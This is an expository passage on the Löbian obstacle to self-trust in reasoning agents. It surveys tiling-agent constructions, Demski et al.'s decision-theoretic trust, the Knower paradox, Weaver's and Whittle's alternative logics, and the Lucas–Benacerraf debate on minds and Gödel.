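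History did have a beginning, but the same circle can occur in a single agent with no history. Suppose its designers introduce a property "acceptable" and tell it that an action is acceptable if and only if the action is safe *or* the agent can prove it acceptable. The agent will then accept any action, including a catastrophic one, even though the definition seems to be only a modest extension of trust to proofs about proofs. The agent can prove "if this action is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable", because that follows directly from the definition. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that the action is acceptable, just as Henkin's sentence H is provable. This holds whatever the action does.

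Fallenstein replies that standard mathematics can describe worlds without a beginning, so a general rule of trust must give sensible results there too. If it doesn't, one can turn the story of the advisors into a formal proof of a contradiction. For a theory that contains its own soundness schema, the result is a proof that the theory is inconsistent.

The parable also suggests that Löb's theorem rules out more than it needs to. The chain is absurd because it never ends, but a chain can end without its members getting weaker. The relaxed rule for M can be extended so that M may act if it has proved A, □A, □□A, or A with any other number of boxes in front. Every prover that announces a theorem must then also announce how many boxes are in front of it. A prover that has proved A directly announces 0. If a prover has A only from another prover that announced 1,584, it must announce at least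 1,585. The number drops at each link back along the chain, so after at most 1,585 links the chain reaches a prover that proved the theorem itself.

Every reasoner in this chain uses PA, so "trust only weaker reasoners" is too strong as a claim about accepting single results. Something must decrease along the chain, but it can be a counter instead of mathematical strength. The counter must be visible. If a prover announces A without its number, M knows only that some number of boxes precedes A, and M has no rule for that case. The method therefore doesn't settle delegation, because an agent that approves a successor today can't know what numbers will accompany the successor's future theorems.

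### Unending sequences of agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a way around the obstacle and found two infinite sequences of agents in which no agent's mathematical strength falls below a fixed level.

A simple attempt to do without weaker reasoners fails. Let U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on be theories that all contain PA, and give each one the soundness schema for the next, so that none includes the schema for itself. The theories differ only in their indices, and PA can prove that adding 1 to every index in a U₀ proof of 0 = 1 gives a U₁ proof of 0 = 1. By the soundness schema for U₁, U₀ proves that U₁ has no such proof, and therefore that U₀ has none either. U₀ thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

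The first technique blocks the renumbering by making each theory's trust conditional. The axioms of Uₙ now state that if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, this condition holds for every n, and a calculation can confirm it for any particular n. So each theory still proves the next one sound. But to show that renumbering always works, U₀ would need to prove that the condition holds at every later stage. That amounts to proving that ZFC is consistent, which PA is too weak to do.

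Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prove that the repaired theories are consistent. Suppose U₀ contained a contradiction. Then one of the conditional axioms used in the proof would have to be false, which is possible only if its condition holds and U₁ proves something false. The same reasoning applies to U₁, then U₂, and so on, so the condition would hold at every stage. A contradiction in U₀ would therefore yield a proof that ZFC is consistent, in a theory only slightly stronger than PA. No such proof exists if ZFC is consistent.

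Unfortunately, U₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held at every stage. It therefore proves that the condition fails at some stage, and hence that ZFC is inconsistent. An agent with this theory never has to give up its false belief, just as the holder of Smullyan's cheque always has another bank to try. The belief could affect what the agent does. For example, it would judge it safe to delay an urgent task until a computer search finds a contradiction in ZFC, because it can prove that the search will end.

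The second technique, which the report calls parametric polymorphism, lets all the agents use one theory, V. V contains PA and a new symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number. Its special axioms are that if κ is greater than 0 and V proves a sentence A, then A is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. So when one agent proves a sentence about κ in V, another agent that relies on the proof gets the same sentence about κ − 1.

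V is consistent because its axioms are true when κ is any natural number. When κ is 0, the special axioms are true because their condition fails. If all the axioms are true when κ is some number n, then everything V proves is also true when κ is n. This is what the special axioms mean when κ is n + 1, so the axioms are true for n + 1 as well.

An agent that uses V acts only if V proves that its action is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose the agent spends one step building a successor that follows the same rule, with the κ steps counted from when the successor acts. If κ is 0, the first agent has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the first agent can conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps, which together with the step already taken makes κ. The agent may therefore build the successor, and the successor may build another in the same way. The designers can conclude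 more than the agents can, because they know that V's theorems are true for every value of κ, which implies that the sequence stays safe for as many steps as they like.

An agent that reasons with V cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If V proved this, it would also prove its own consistency, by the special axiom for 0 = 1, and Gödel's second theorem rules that out if V is consistent. So the agent must leave open whether its guarantee covers even a single step. It is also unclear what κ refers to in the agent's world, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe V.

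Both constructions contain the falling number that the thesis advisors lacked. In V it is κ. In the conditional theories the index rises, but the agents are sure the chain stops at the contradiction they expect to find in ZFC, so for them the number of steps left falls. Only the designers see the chain as unending. Weaver calls the two constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone poses the problem differently. Weaver's own scheme for delegation also relies on unspecified numbers.

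Soares (2014) reports in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that Fallenstein and Soares had shown that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments about which the agents can prove some basic favourable facts. Soares adds that causal graphs, which represent what affects what, are one such environment when they have a particular structure.

### Reasoners that allow for error

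Real reasoners aren't certain of anything, including their own conclusions. If Ada gives Ben's theorem a 99.9% chance of being true and occasionally asks to see a proof, she seems to get everything she wanted without asserting the soundness schema. People often rely on each other this way. One could even say that an ideal reasoner *should* slightly doubt both its own conclusions and an equal's.

Fallenstein agrees in the MIRI interview that no practical AI will find a proof that its actions lead to good outcomes, and calls the proof-based agent a toy model. But Fallenstein thinks the obstacle still matters, partly because Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results that use self-reference to show what a system cannot do. The family includes Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently powerful language cannot define its own truth, and Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every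 program, whether it will run forever. Similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities, so Fallenstein doubts that using probabilities is enough to remove the problem.

The other reason is that small risks add up over many rewrites. If each of 1,000 rewrites preserves an agent's goals with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. Fallenstein has billions of rewrites in mind. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would give the goals at least a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites. The only way Fallenstein knows to become that confident about situations nobody can test beforehand is a machine-checked formal proof.

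Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested starting from a martingale instead. Steinhardt described it as a statistical process whose failures are correlated, so the total risk can stay bounded over a very long time even if every step involves some chance. Fallenstein accepts that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but replies that most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

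The argument from long sequences holds for the cases it covers, but those are few. A patient who relies on a doctor, or Ada when she borrows one theorem, does not depend on a sequence of a billion steps and can accept a small risk. The argument also shows only that someone should prove things about each rewrite, not that the agent has to prove its own theory sound. As Fallenstein points out, a proof about a program on an ideal computer still leaves the behavior of the real hardware a matter of probability. The argument from self-reference was, in 2013, a conjecture about what probabilistic reasoners would be unable to do. Fallenstein hoped mainly that the results about proofs would lead to insights, and did not expect future designs to use them directly.

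### Trust as having no wish to interfere

More recently, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, proposed a different definition of trust in a successor, under which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The first agent only has to expect no gain from modifying the second, and doesn't have to prove that everything the second concludes is true. The two can also be the same agent at different times, in which case trust means not wanting to modify oneself.

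Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agents follow updateless decision theory, so each does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a policy in advance, with an action for every possible observation. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because some policy without rewriting produces the same behaviour. The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every action. The agent never has to trust one decision when making another, so the Vingean principle isn't met.

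The other version chooses each action when the occasion arises, and it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erase its memory of the first choice before the second. It knows that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red. Such an agent has reason to rewrite itself. The first theorem about this version excludes such cases by making, in the paper's words, "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that [the agent] believes its own decisions are good".

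Their best theorem goes further and covers an agent that knows what rule its later self will use but not which action the rule will select. Forcing a particular later action can't be worth more than the best available combination of a present and a later action. The theorem crucially assumes that leaving the later self free to choose is worth at least as much as that best combination, so the agent gains nothing by forcing the action. The theorem also severely restricts self-modification, since each modification may change only one later choice.

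The crucial assumption, called "Faith in Joint Argmax", is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. It plays much the same role as the soundness schema in step 3 of the original argument, because the agent assumes that whatever its successor selects will be as good as the best. Nobody has shown that this leads to contradiction in the way the soundness schema does. But the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, and Demski and colleagues, who call their results mathematical sketches, leave the limits on that kind of self-reference to a more careful treatment.

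A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, loosens the assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The error doesn't grow in the proof, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than making no change. Removing even that apparent gain would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, at a rate that holds for every modification the agent might consider, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

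Demski has since turned to a case where the two reasoners differ from the start. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme (*Abram Demski*), he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and models trust with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy and another progress by AI, and Demski asks when one should trust the other.

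## The view that the limit comes from how belief is formalised

Löb's theorem stops Ada from trusting an equal because her belief works like provability in a theory of arithmetic. A logician can model belief differently, by giving it other axioms, attaching it to something other than sentences, or letting an agent act on claims it has not proved. Several authors argue that the obstacle to trusting equals comes from such modelling choices and that other choices would remove it. Two older results complicate their case by showing that contradictions about knowledge and belief can arise even when neither is identified with proof.

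### The Knower

Consider the sentence "You do not know that this sentence is true." If you knew it, it would be true, because whatever anyone knows is true, and then you would not know it. So you do not know it. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true. You have just proved it, so it seems that you know it after all.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox, called the Knower, in 1960, and in 1963 Montague turned it into a theorem about formal theories. Take a theory T and add a predicate K, with K(A) read as "A is known". Unlike □, K has no definition in terms of proofs. T only has to treat it as follows:

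- Factivity: T proves K(A) → A, for every sentence A.
- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T also proves K(A).

T is then inconsistent:

1. N ↔ ¬K(N). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence N equivalent to "N is not known".
2. K(N) → N. This is factivity.
3. K(N) → ¬K(N). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(N), because K(N) implies its own negation.
5. N, by lines 1 and 4.
6. K(N), by necessitation, since T has proved N. This contradicts line 4.

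In *Languages with Self-Reference II*, Perlis (1988) gives a version of this derivation and points out that it uses no other assumptions about knowledge. Necessitation is the condition D1, so the Knower paradox doesn't depend on D2 or D3. If K is read as provability in T, the derivation gives another quick proof that no consistent theory proves its whole soundness schema.

Schwarz observes that the paradox also doesn't require a program that could list everything you know, so it isn't a problem only for machines. The easiest way to block it is to deny that you can come to know N by working through the proof, but that is hard to believe when the proof has six lines. Schwarz concludes, more drastically, that the assumptions are built into our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief, and that these concepts are therefore subtly inconsistent, as our concept of truth is. They cause no trouble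 in most contexts, but Schwarz thinks no serious philosophical argument should rest on them.

A reader of Schwarz's essay suspected that the Knower is only a version of the Liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). Define K*(A) as "A is true and the sky is blue". K* is factive, so lines 1 to 5 also work for a matching sentence N*, and they prove that N* is true and K*(N*) is false. Since N* is true, K*(N*) can be false only if the sky isn't blue. This result doesn't reveal a problem with the concept of blueness, so the Knower may not reveal one with the concept of knowledge. Schwarz agreed that paradoxes are not very surprising for a predicate that implies truth, and gave this as a reason for studying belief, which can be false.

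### Thomason's version for belief

In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that belief has a similar problem. Suppose an agent believes a suitable theory of arithmetic and meets four conditions:

- If the agent believes A, the agent believes that they believe A.
- For every A, the agent believes "if I believe A, then A".
- The agent believes every logically valid sentence.
- If the agent believes A and also believes A → C, the agent believes C.

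Such an agent believes every sentence. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that arithmetic proves equivalent to "I do not believe D", and the agent believes this equivalence. The agent also believes "if I believe D, then D", and therefore "if I believe D, then I do not believe D". So the agent concludes "I do not believe D", and hence D. Since the agent now believes D, by the first condition the agent also believes "I believe D". This contradicts "I do not believe D", and every sentence follows from a contradiction.

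The conditions require the agent to *think* their beliefs are true, but the beliefs don't have to be true. This makes the agent conceited in Smullyan's sense. Smullyan's conceited visitor ended up with one false belief about a native. Thomason's agent does much worse because they also notice what they believe.

An agent can avoid Thomason's result by giving up the second condition, but the weaker limit that Schwarz described remains. If a program can list the agent's mathematical beliefs, those beliefs and their consequences in PA can't consistently include the claim that they are consistent. Schwarz also sketches a proof that the limit holds without such a program if, whenever the agent believes something, they believe that they believe it. So even an agent whose mind no program could imitate would face the same limit if they were aware of their own beliefs.

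### Belief as an operator

Many logicians took these results to mean that knowledge and belief should not be formalised as predicates of sentences. A predicate, such as "is long" or "is provable", attaches to a name, so using one to say that Ada believes snow is white requires a name for the sentence "snow is white". The alternative is an *operator*, which attaches directly to a statement, as "not" does. Read this way, "Ada believes that" applies to "snow is white" without naming it. On this view, Ada believes a proposition, and someone who expresses it in French believes the same thing.

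This matters because the diagonal lemma applies only to predicates. The usual logics of knowledge treat "knows that" as an operator and have no names for their own sentences, so N cannot be constructed in them. The best known of these logics, S5, is consistent even though it has both factivity and necessitation.

Perlis argues that S5 is consistent only because its language is so limited. Ordinary speakers talk about sentences, for instance when they say that a remark would have been clearer with "John" in place of "Mr Smith". They also say that someone has a false belief without saying which one. An operator can't express this without further machinery, because it has to be followed by a particular statement. The inference from belief to truth, "whatever a rational agent believes is true", covers all of the agent's beliefs, so an operator can likewise express only its individual instances.

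Suppose we keep knowledge as an operator but let the language describe its own sentences and call them true. The truth predicate must be restricted, or the Liar paradox will produce a contradiction even without knowledge. Perlis uses a known repair that treats "A is not true" as though it meant "the negation of A is true", and this is consistent in ordinary logic. But the operator can now apply to "x is true", giving "the agent knows that x is true". Since x stands for the name of a sentence, this phrase is a knowledge *predicate* built from the operator. The repair doesn't affect "the agent does not know that x is true", because the negation comes before "know" and not before "true". We can therefore again construct a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this" and derive the Knower paradox. Perlis concludes that S5 becomes inconsistent with these additions, as does any weaker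 logic that has factivity, necessitation and modus ponens for knowledge.

Perlis has a second argument that doesn't name sentences. Suppose a logic has an operator Sub, where Sub(X, Y, Z) is equivalent to the result of replacing every occurrence of Z in X, except the last, with Y. For any formula P, let F be Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P). Carrying out the replacement turns F into its own negation, so F ↔ ¬F. This argument is less damaging to the operator view than the first, since it doesn't mention knowledge and the same device makes theories that use predicates inconsistent too. But it supports Perlis's main claim that operators and predicates are equally safe or unsafe once both can describe substitution.

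The operator view also has a drawback that Montague had noticed. Suppose Bill and Kathy share a telephone number, and John knows only Bill's. In ordinary logic, "Bill's number" can be replaced with "Kathy's number" because the two are the same, so "John believes that Bill's number is 277-1265" would imply that John believes Kathy's number is 277-1265. Operators need special rules to prevent such replacements, but predicates don't, because they apply to quoted sentences and ordinary logic doesn't allow these replacements inside quotation marks.

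Perlis's own remedy separates the two assumptions that clash in the Knower by making knowledge factive and applying necessitation only to belief. Knowledge is true belief, so an agent that proves N believes N but does not automatically know it. The resulting theory is consistent, but it proves less about the agent's knowledge of odd sentences. For example, it proves that the agent knows "the cat is on the mat or it isn't", but not that the agent knows "Z or not Z" when Z is equivalent to "I do not believe Z". Since belief in this theory is provability, the theory also can't prove in general that what the agent believes is true.

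Perlis thinks the underlying mistake is to ignore how beliefs change over time. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs and notices this. It now has a third belief, "I have exactly two beliefs", which is false, although it correctly describes the beliefs the agent had a moment ago. Perlis suggests that all self-examination is like this, and that formal theories run into problems when they treat the successive stages as one. This is a natural account of the Knower, but it gives Ada little help with an equal reasoner, because an agent that vouches only for its earlier beliefs is vouching for a weaker reasoner than it is now.

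### A substitute for truth

Weaver keeps belief as a predicate of sentences but changes what the agent concludes from a proof. The new predicate is "assertible", which applies to a sentence that has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's axioms relate the assertibility of a complex sentence to that of simpler ones. For example, "A and C" is assertible exactly when both A and C are, and a general statement is assertible exactly when all its instances are. Another axiom, called capture, is "if A, then A is assertible". The reverse, "if A is assertible, then A", is not an axiom.

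Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. To assert A in this logic is to have a proof of it, and anyone with a proof of A can see that A has one, which makes Capture plausible. Without this reading, Capture would look far too strong, since the corresponding claim about PA, "if A is true, then A is provable", is false.

Both omissions are necessary. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by capture, which contradicts L. So L is false, and "not L" is assertible. The missing axiom, "if L is assertible, then L", would then imply that L is not assertible. But that is equivalent to L, so we would have a contradiction. Without the axiom, the argument stops at "not L". If we also assumed that L is either assertible or not, the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

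Weaver builds the full system from a theory S that extends PA, the axioms for "assertible", and one more axiom stating that all of these axioms are assertible. The system can then prove, as a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible, because each proof starts from assertible axioms and modus ponens leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though it doesn't prove that it is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

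An agent can use this if its designers allow it to act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A. Weaver shows that such an agent can handle all four cases that M could not. Weaver also proves that if the starting theory is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, so the arrangement is safe.

That "if" matters. Suppose S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". S is consistent, and so is the system built on it. But this system proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists. It also proves that all its theorems are assertible, so it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and then that every statement is. The new rule therefore permits the agent to take any action. The proof that all theorems are assertible works the same way for this theory as for a sound one, so it gives the agent no evidence about whether its own theory is sound.

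The axioms also never establish that any sentence is *not* assertible. Weaver notes that if S is consistent, one can interpret "assertible" as applying to every sentence without violating any axiom. Under that interpretation, "all my theorems are assertible" is true but worthless. Its value comes from the intended meaning of "assertible" and the rule for acting, both of which the designers supply.

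To handle delegation, Weaver's scheme uses degrees of assertibility. Success is assertible to degree κ if it is "assertible that it is assertible that …" the agent succeeds, κ times over. The first agent acts only if it can prove that its action makes success assertible to degree κ₁. The second agent does the same with κ₂, and the axioms state that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. When the first agent reasons about the second agent's proofs, it gains one extra "assertible", which is what it needs to meet its own standard. All the agents use the same system. But the axioms continue the sequence κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ forever, each smaller than the last, so no whole numbers fit them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

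### Theories that prove their own consistency

In *Proving Unprovability*, Whittle (2017) argues against the assumption that any reasonable theory of its own proofs must satisfy D1, D2 and D3. If we accept a theory, we presumably accept that it is consistent, so we should be able to extend it to a theory that proves its own consistency.

A simple change to the definition of a proof lets PA prove that no sentence and its negation both have proofs in the new sense. Under this definition, a proof of A counts only if no proof of the negation of A is as short or shorter. If PA is consistent, the change removes no theorems. But the same change would make even the logician Gottlob Frege's inconsistent system of 1893 "consistent". Whittle rejects such definitions because they make the question trivial.

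Whittle instead adds a new predicate Pr to a theory T, intended to mean "provable in the extended theory". Two rules let us infer Pr(A) once we have proved A, and ¬Pr(A) once we have disproved A. The second rule fits the intended meaning because a consistent theory doesn't prove what it disproves. An axiom adds that whatever follows logically from provable sentences is provable. The extended theory, U, disproves 0 = 1, so it proves ¬Pr(0 = 1). A sentence and its negation together imply 0 = 1, so if both were provable, 0 = 1 would be too. U therefore proves that no sentence is provable along with its negation. Whittle shows that U is sound if T is.

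Gödel's argument doesn't apply to Pr because U lacks D3. Whenever U proves A, it also proves Pr(A), but it can't prove for every A that Pr(A) implies Pr(Pr(A)). In Smullyan's terms, U is like a type 3 reasoner, who believes that they believe A whenever they believe A, but has no general belief that they do this. Such a reasoner can believe themselves consistent without becoming inconsistent.

Löb's theorem fails for Pr as well. PA can't prove "if 3 × 5 = 35 is provable, then 3 × 5 = 35". U can prove this when provability is expressed by Pr, because U disproves 3 × 5 = 35 and so proves that the equation isn't provable. The same holds for every false numerical equation.

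This still doesn't give Ada what she wanted. Suppose she and Ben both use U, and she learns Pr(X) for some X she hasn't settled. To infer X, she needs Pr(X) → X. U proves this conditional if it can prove or disprove X, but it derives the conditional from that proof or disproof, so Ada would have to settle X first. U can't prove the conditional for every X, because U also has necessitation, the rule that leads from A to Pr(A), and the two together would produce the Knower paradox. Whittle acknowledges that no theory of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

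There is a second gap, between having a coded proof and satisfying Pr. If a program can check U's proofs, U also contains the standard arithmetical formula for "some number codes a proof of A in U", and Gödel's second theorem still applies to that formula. So U can't prove that every sentence with a coded proof satisfies Pr. If it could, then with ¬Pr(0 = 1) it could prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is the standard statement of its consistency. Ada's reliable record of Ben's search is evidence about a coded proof, and U has no general principle that lets her infer Pr(X) from that, let alone X.

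Another of Whittle's theories keeps D3 along with the other two derivability conditions and still proves its own consistency, but its language is too weak to describe its own sentences in detail. The theory can contain any amount of arithmetic, as long as Pr applies to sentences directly and not to their code numbers, which would bring back the diagonal lemma. This shows that Gödel's second theorem depends on self-reference as well as on arithmetic. However, a reasoner who can't examine their own sentences is a poor model of someone who thinks about their own beliefs.

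The most radical theory gives up some ordinary logic. Whittle takes the idea from Haim Gaifman's work on truth. Suppose Gottlob says at noon, "What Gottlob says at noon is not true." Trying to decide whether this is true leads back to the same remark, so it is neither true nor false. If Bertrand later says, "What Gottlob says at noon is not true," he is right, even though he uses the same words. Whittle's theory treats proofs similarly. Let c name the sentence "c is not provable". The theory proves that the sentence "c is not provable" is not provable, and it proves that c is that sentence, but it doesn't allow us to infer from these that c is not provable. It therefore blocks some instances of replacing equals with equals, and even of modus ponens. Unlike U, however, the theory can state that its own problematic sentences are unprovable.

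Whittle defends all these constructions by arguing that every theory about its own proofs has to lack something desirable. Tarski's theorem puts similar limits on languages that contain their own word for "true", and logicians responded by designing languages that give up one feature or another, rather than concluding that no reasonable language can discuss its own truth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Gödel proved that no theory can certify its own consistency, however consistency is described. It has less force for the inference from belief to truth, because the step from Pr(X) to X is one of the features U gives up.

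### Repairing the logics of knowledge

While Whittle changes theories of proof, Ahrenbach proposes changing the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach claims that the popular logics "crash", meaning that they prove Löb's theorem and become inconsistent once agents can consider self-referential sentences. The claim applies to S5, the weaker logic S4 that Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge, the standard logic of belief KD45, and a combined logic by Kraus and Lehmann.

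KD45, for example, has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. So "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true" holds, because its condition is false, and by necessitation the agent believes it. KD45 also has *positive introspection*, the principle that if the agent believes A, they believe that they believe it. This serves as D3, so with a suitable self-referential sentence Löb's theorem follows, and the agent believes the contradiction, contrary to the axiom.

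None of this happens in these logics as people normally use them. The logics treat belief as an operator, their languages contain no diagonal lemma, and they are consistent. Ahrenbach anticipates this reply and gives two answers. First, people can think about self-referential sentences, so a logic of human belief should be able to express them. Second, many applications already include such sentences, because game theorists reason about common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge, so the definition refers to itself.

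The first answer is reasonable and agrees with Perlis, but the second doesn't work. In the usual semantics, an agent believes A if A holds in every situation the agent considers possible. If there is only one situation, and everyone considers it possible, then an agent knows or believes a statement exactly when it is true. The condition for common knowledge of A becomes "A is common knowledge if and only if A is true and A is common knowledge", which we can meet by counting every truth as common knowledge. Löb's proof needs a sentence ψ equivalent to "if I believe ψ, then 0 = 1". Here ψ would be equivalent to its own negation, so no such sentence exists, and adding common knowledge to S5 therefore doesn't supply one. Both definitions are circular, but only Löb's sentence refers to itself in the "if" part of a conditional, which has the effect of a negation.

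So the standard logics work for their usual purposes, such as describing what card players know about each other's hands, but fail if someone adds unrestricted self-reference. Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics that are meant to work even then. Both drop positive introspection and the principle that agents always know what they don't know. They keep the principles that knowledge is factive and implies belief, and that agents never believe contradictions. In place of the dropped principles, the stronger logic requires that an agent who believes A does not also believe that they don't know A. The weaker one requires only that the agent does not *know* that they don't know A. Ahrenbach thinks the weaker requirement suits a cautious person, who can believe something without being sure that the belief amounts to knowledge.

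Without positive introspection, Löb's proof fails in both logics. But both keep factivity and necessitation for knowledge, which are the only principles the Knower paradox needs. If either logic contains a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", the six lines again produce a contradiction. Ahrenbach can't object that the logics have no such sentence, since the case against S5 depends on requiring them to have one. The same derivation doesn't work for belief, because neither logic assumes that beliefs are true. Ahrenbach considers giving up factivity instead, but says that this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy and leaves it for others to defend.

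### Trust without a proof of soundness

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* leaves the logic unchanged and questions what trust requires. Soundness, the essay argues, concerns how symbols relate to the world. A chess program that was never given the rule for castling can follow its rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about real games, and no proof inside its system would reveal this. Every agent that acts on its reasoning therefore assumes, without proof, that its conclusions hold in the world. The essay calls this a metalogical belief and compares it to our reliance on past experience, which David Hume argued no purely logical argument can justify. If Ada makes this assumption about proofs in her system L, it covers proofs in L from any source, including Ben. She should hold it tentatively and revise it when her conclusions turn out wrong.

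A commenter replied that writing down Ada's assumption gives a new system, L′, in which she can trust L but not L′ itself. Ada could then trust agents that use L, but not agents that share her assumption, including herself. The essay's author answered that the assumption doesn't belong in any system Ada uses for proofs. She only needs Ben to produce valid proofs in L, whatever else he believes.

The commenter also asked what Ada would now do differently. If she merely has an interpretation of her symbols available, the original arguments still apply to her. If she concludes that her own reasoning is sound, she runs into Gödel's second theorem. If her designers stop worrying about the matter, she is no more capable than before. The author's position was that Ada's reasoning doesn't change, but she no longer has to prove that it is sound.

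Much of the disagreement was about what "trust" means. The author argued that agents obviously trust themselves, since they act on their own conclusions, so a definition under which they can't must be faulty. The commenter meant a willingness to hand over important tasks, and an agent that acts only on proofs lacks that willingness towards its equals, however one defines the word. Much later, the commenter admitted to having been too stubborn about a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

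The author is right that it would be odd for Ada to act on her own proofs in L and refuse to act on Ben's. In practice the proposal resembles the relaxed rule for M, which could act on □A wherever it could act on A. It also avoids the endless chain of thesis advisors, because it accepts only genuine proofs in L, so someone must have proved each theorem.

The difficulty returns when Ben wants to build a helper of his own, Cara. Suppose Ada lets Ben take any action that he can support with a proof in L, and Ben would give Cara the same rule. He thinks this is safe because whatever is proved in L is true in the world, but he has no proof of this in L, so Ada's rule doesn't allow him to build Cara. Ada could widen the rule to cover decisions that also rest on this unproved assumption. But then she would be trusting reasoners who use L′, as the commenter said she would have to, and her only justification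 would be that her designers built her that way.

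## Whether a reasoner can know that it is itself sound

So far, Ada has had trouble trusting Ben, or a successor she might build. But she could also try to infer truth from her own beliefs, reasoning that she is rational, so whatever she believes is true. If Ada knows that everything she proves is true, she knows that her theory is consistent. She can then conclude that her Gödel sentence G is true, although her theory doesn't prove it. Some philosophers think that people can reason this way about themselves and that no machine can.

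### The argument from one's own consistency

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gave the best-known version. In outline:

1. Suppose some machine can do everything my mind can do.
2. The statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some theory F.
3. F contains simple arithmetic, because I can do arithmetic.
4. F is consistent.
5. So F does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and G is true.
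6. I can follow this reasoning, so I can see that G is true.
7. The machine can't produce G as true, so it can't do everything my mind can do.

Step 4 introduces the assumption about oneself, but step 6 also requires that I *know* F is consistent. Otherwise, Gödel's reasoning gives me only "if F is consistent, then G is true", which F also proves.

Lucas argued that a mind may assert its own consistency. He granted that people contradict themselves, but said they do so by mistake and withdraw one of the two claims when they notice. He added that people are selective about what they assert, whereas an inconsistent theory proves everything, and that a person can resolve not to tolerate contradictions. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of consistency inside the system, but Lucas saw no objection to an informal argument from outside it.

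These are fair reasons to think that a careful person's beliefs, with the slips removed, are consistent. But they support the claim "my beliefs are consistent", while Step 6 needs the claim "F is consistent", where F is given as a list of axioms or a program. That can be much harder to know. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) gives the example of PA plus the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false, PA could refute it, so this theory is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the theory was consistent. A mind that could judge the consistency of every theory could settle every question of this type, which no program can do. Koellner points out that anyone who starts by claiming this ability has already assumed the conclusion.

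### Not knowing which machine one is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, rebuilt the argument to find out exactly what it refutes. He grants that I can prove only truths, and that I can therefore prove that the things I can prove are consistent. A contradiction follows if some program, say number j, meets three conditions:

- I can prove that program j's theorems include enough arithmetic.
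- I can prove that everything program j proves follows from what I can prove.
- Program j proves everything that follows from what I can prove.

The first two conditions imply that I can prove program j is consistent, in the arithmetical form that Gödel's theorem requires. The third implies that program j proves this too, and program j is therefore inconsistent. But its theorems all follow from what I can prove, so I would also be inconsistent.

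Lucas concludes that no program meets the third condition. Benacerraf replies that Gödel's theorems show only that the three conditions can't all hold, so one could give up either of the others instead. Perhaps I am a machine with a program so complex that I can't find out what it is. I could then prove that "what I can prove" is consistent without ever proving that what program j proves is consistent, although the two descriptions refer to the same statements. Even if I were shown a machine with my own program, in a form I could read, I couldn't establish both that it could do arithmetic and that I could prove everything it proves.

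Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, objected that this makes mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine, empty or worse. The mechanist says that some program is me, yet for each program there is an argument that it isn't. But each of these arguments requires me to verify that I can prove everything the program proves. If I can't verify this for the program that is mine, I have no such argument against it.

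Lucas also proposed getting the missing premise from the mechanist. Anyone who claims that a theory T is equivalent to me must grant that T is consistent, and I can then conclude that T's Gödel sentence is true. This has the same weakness as Ada's reliance on Ben's word. I learned that T is consistent from someone else, and the same conclusion might follow from T if that information were added to it. Chalmers (1995) makes the general point in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a system can learn of its own consistency from external sources, and that a contradiction arises only if it reaches this knowledge unaided.

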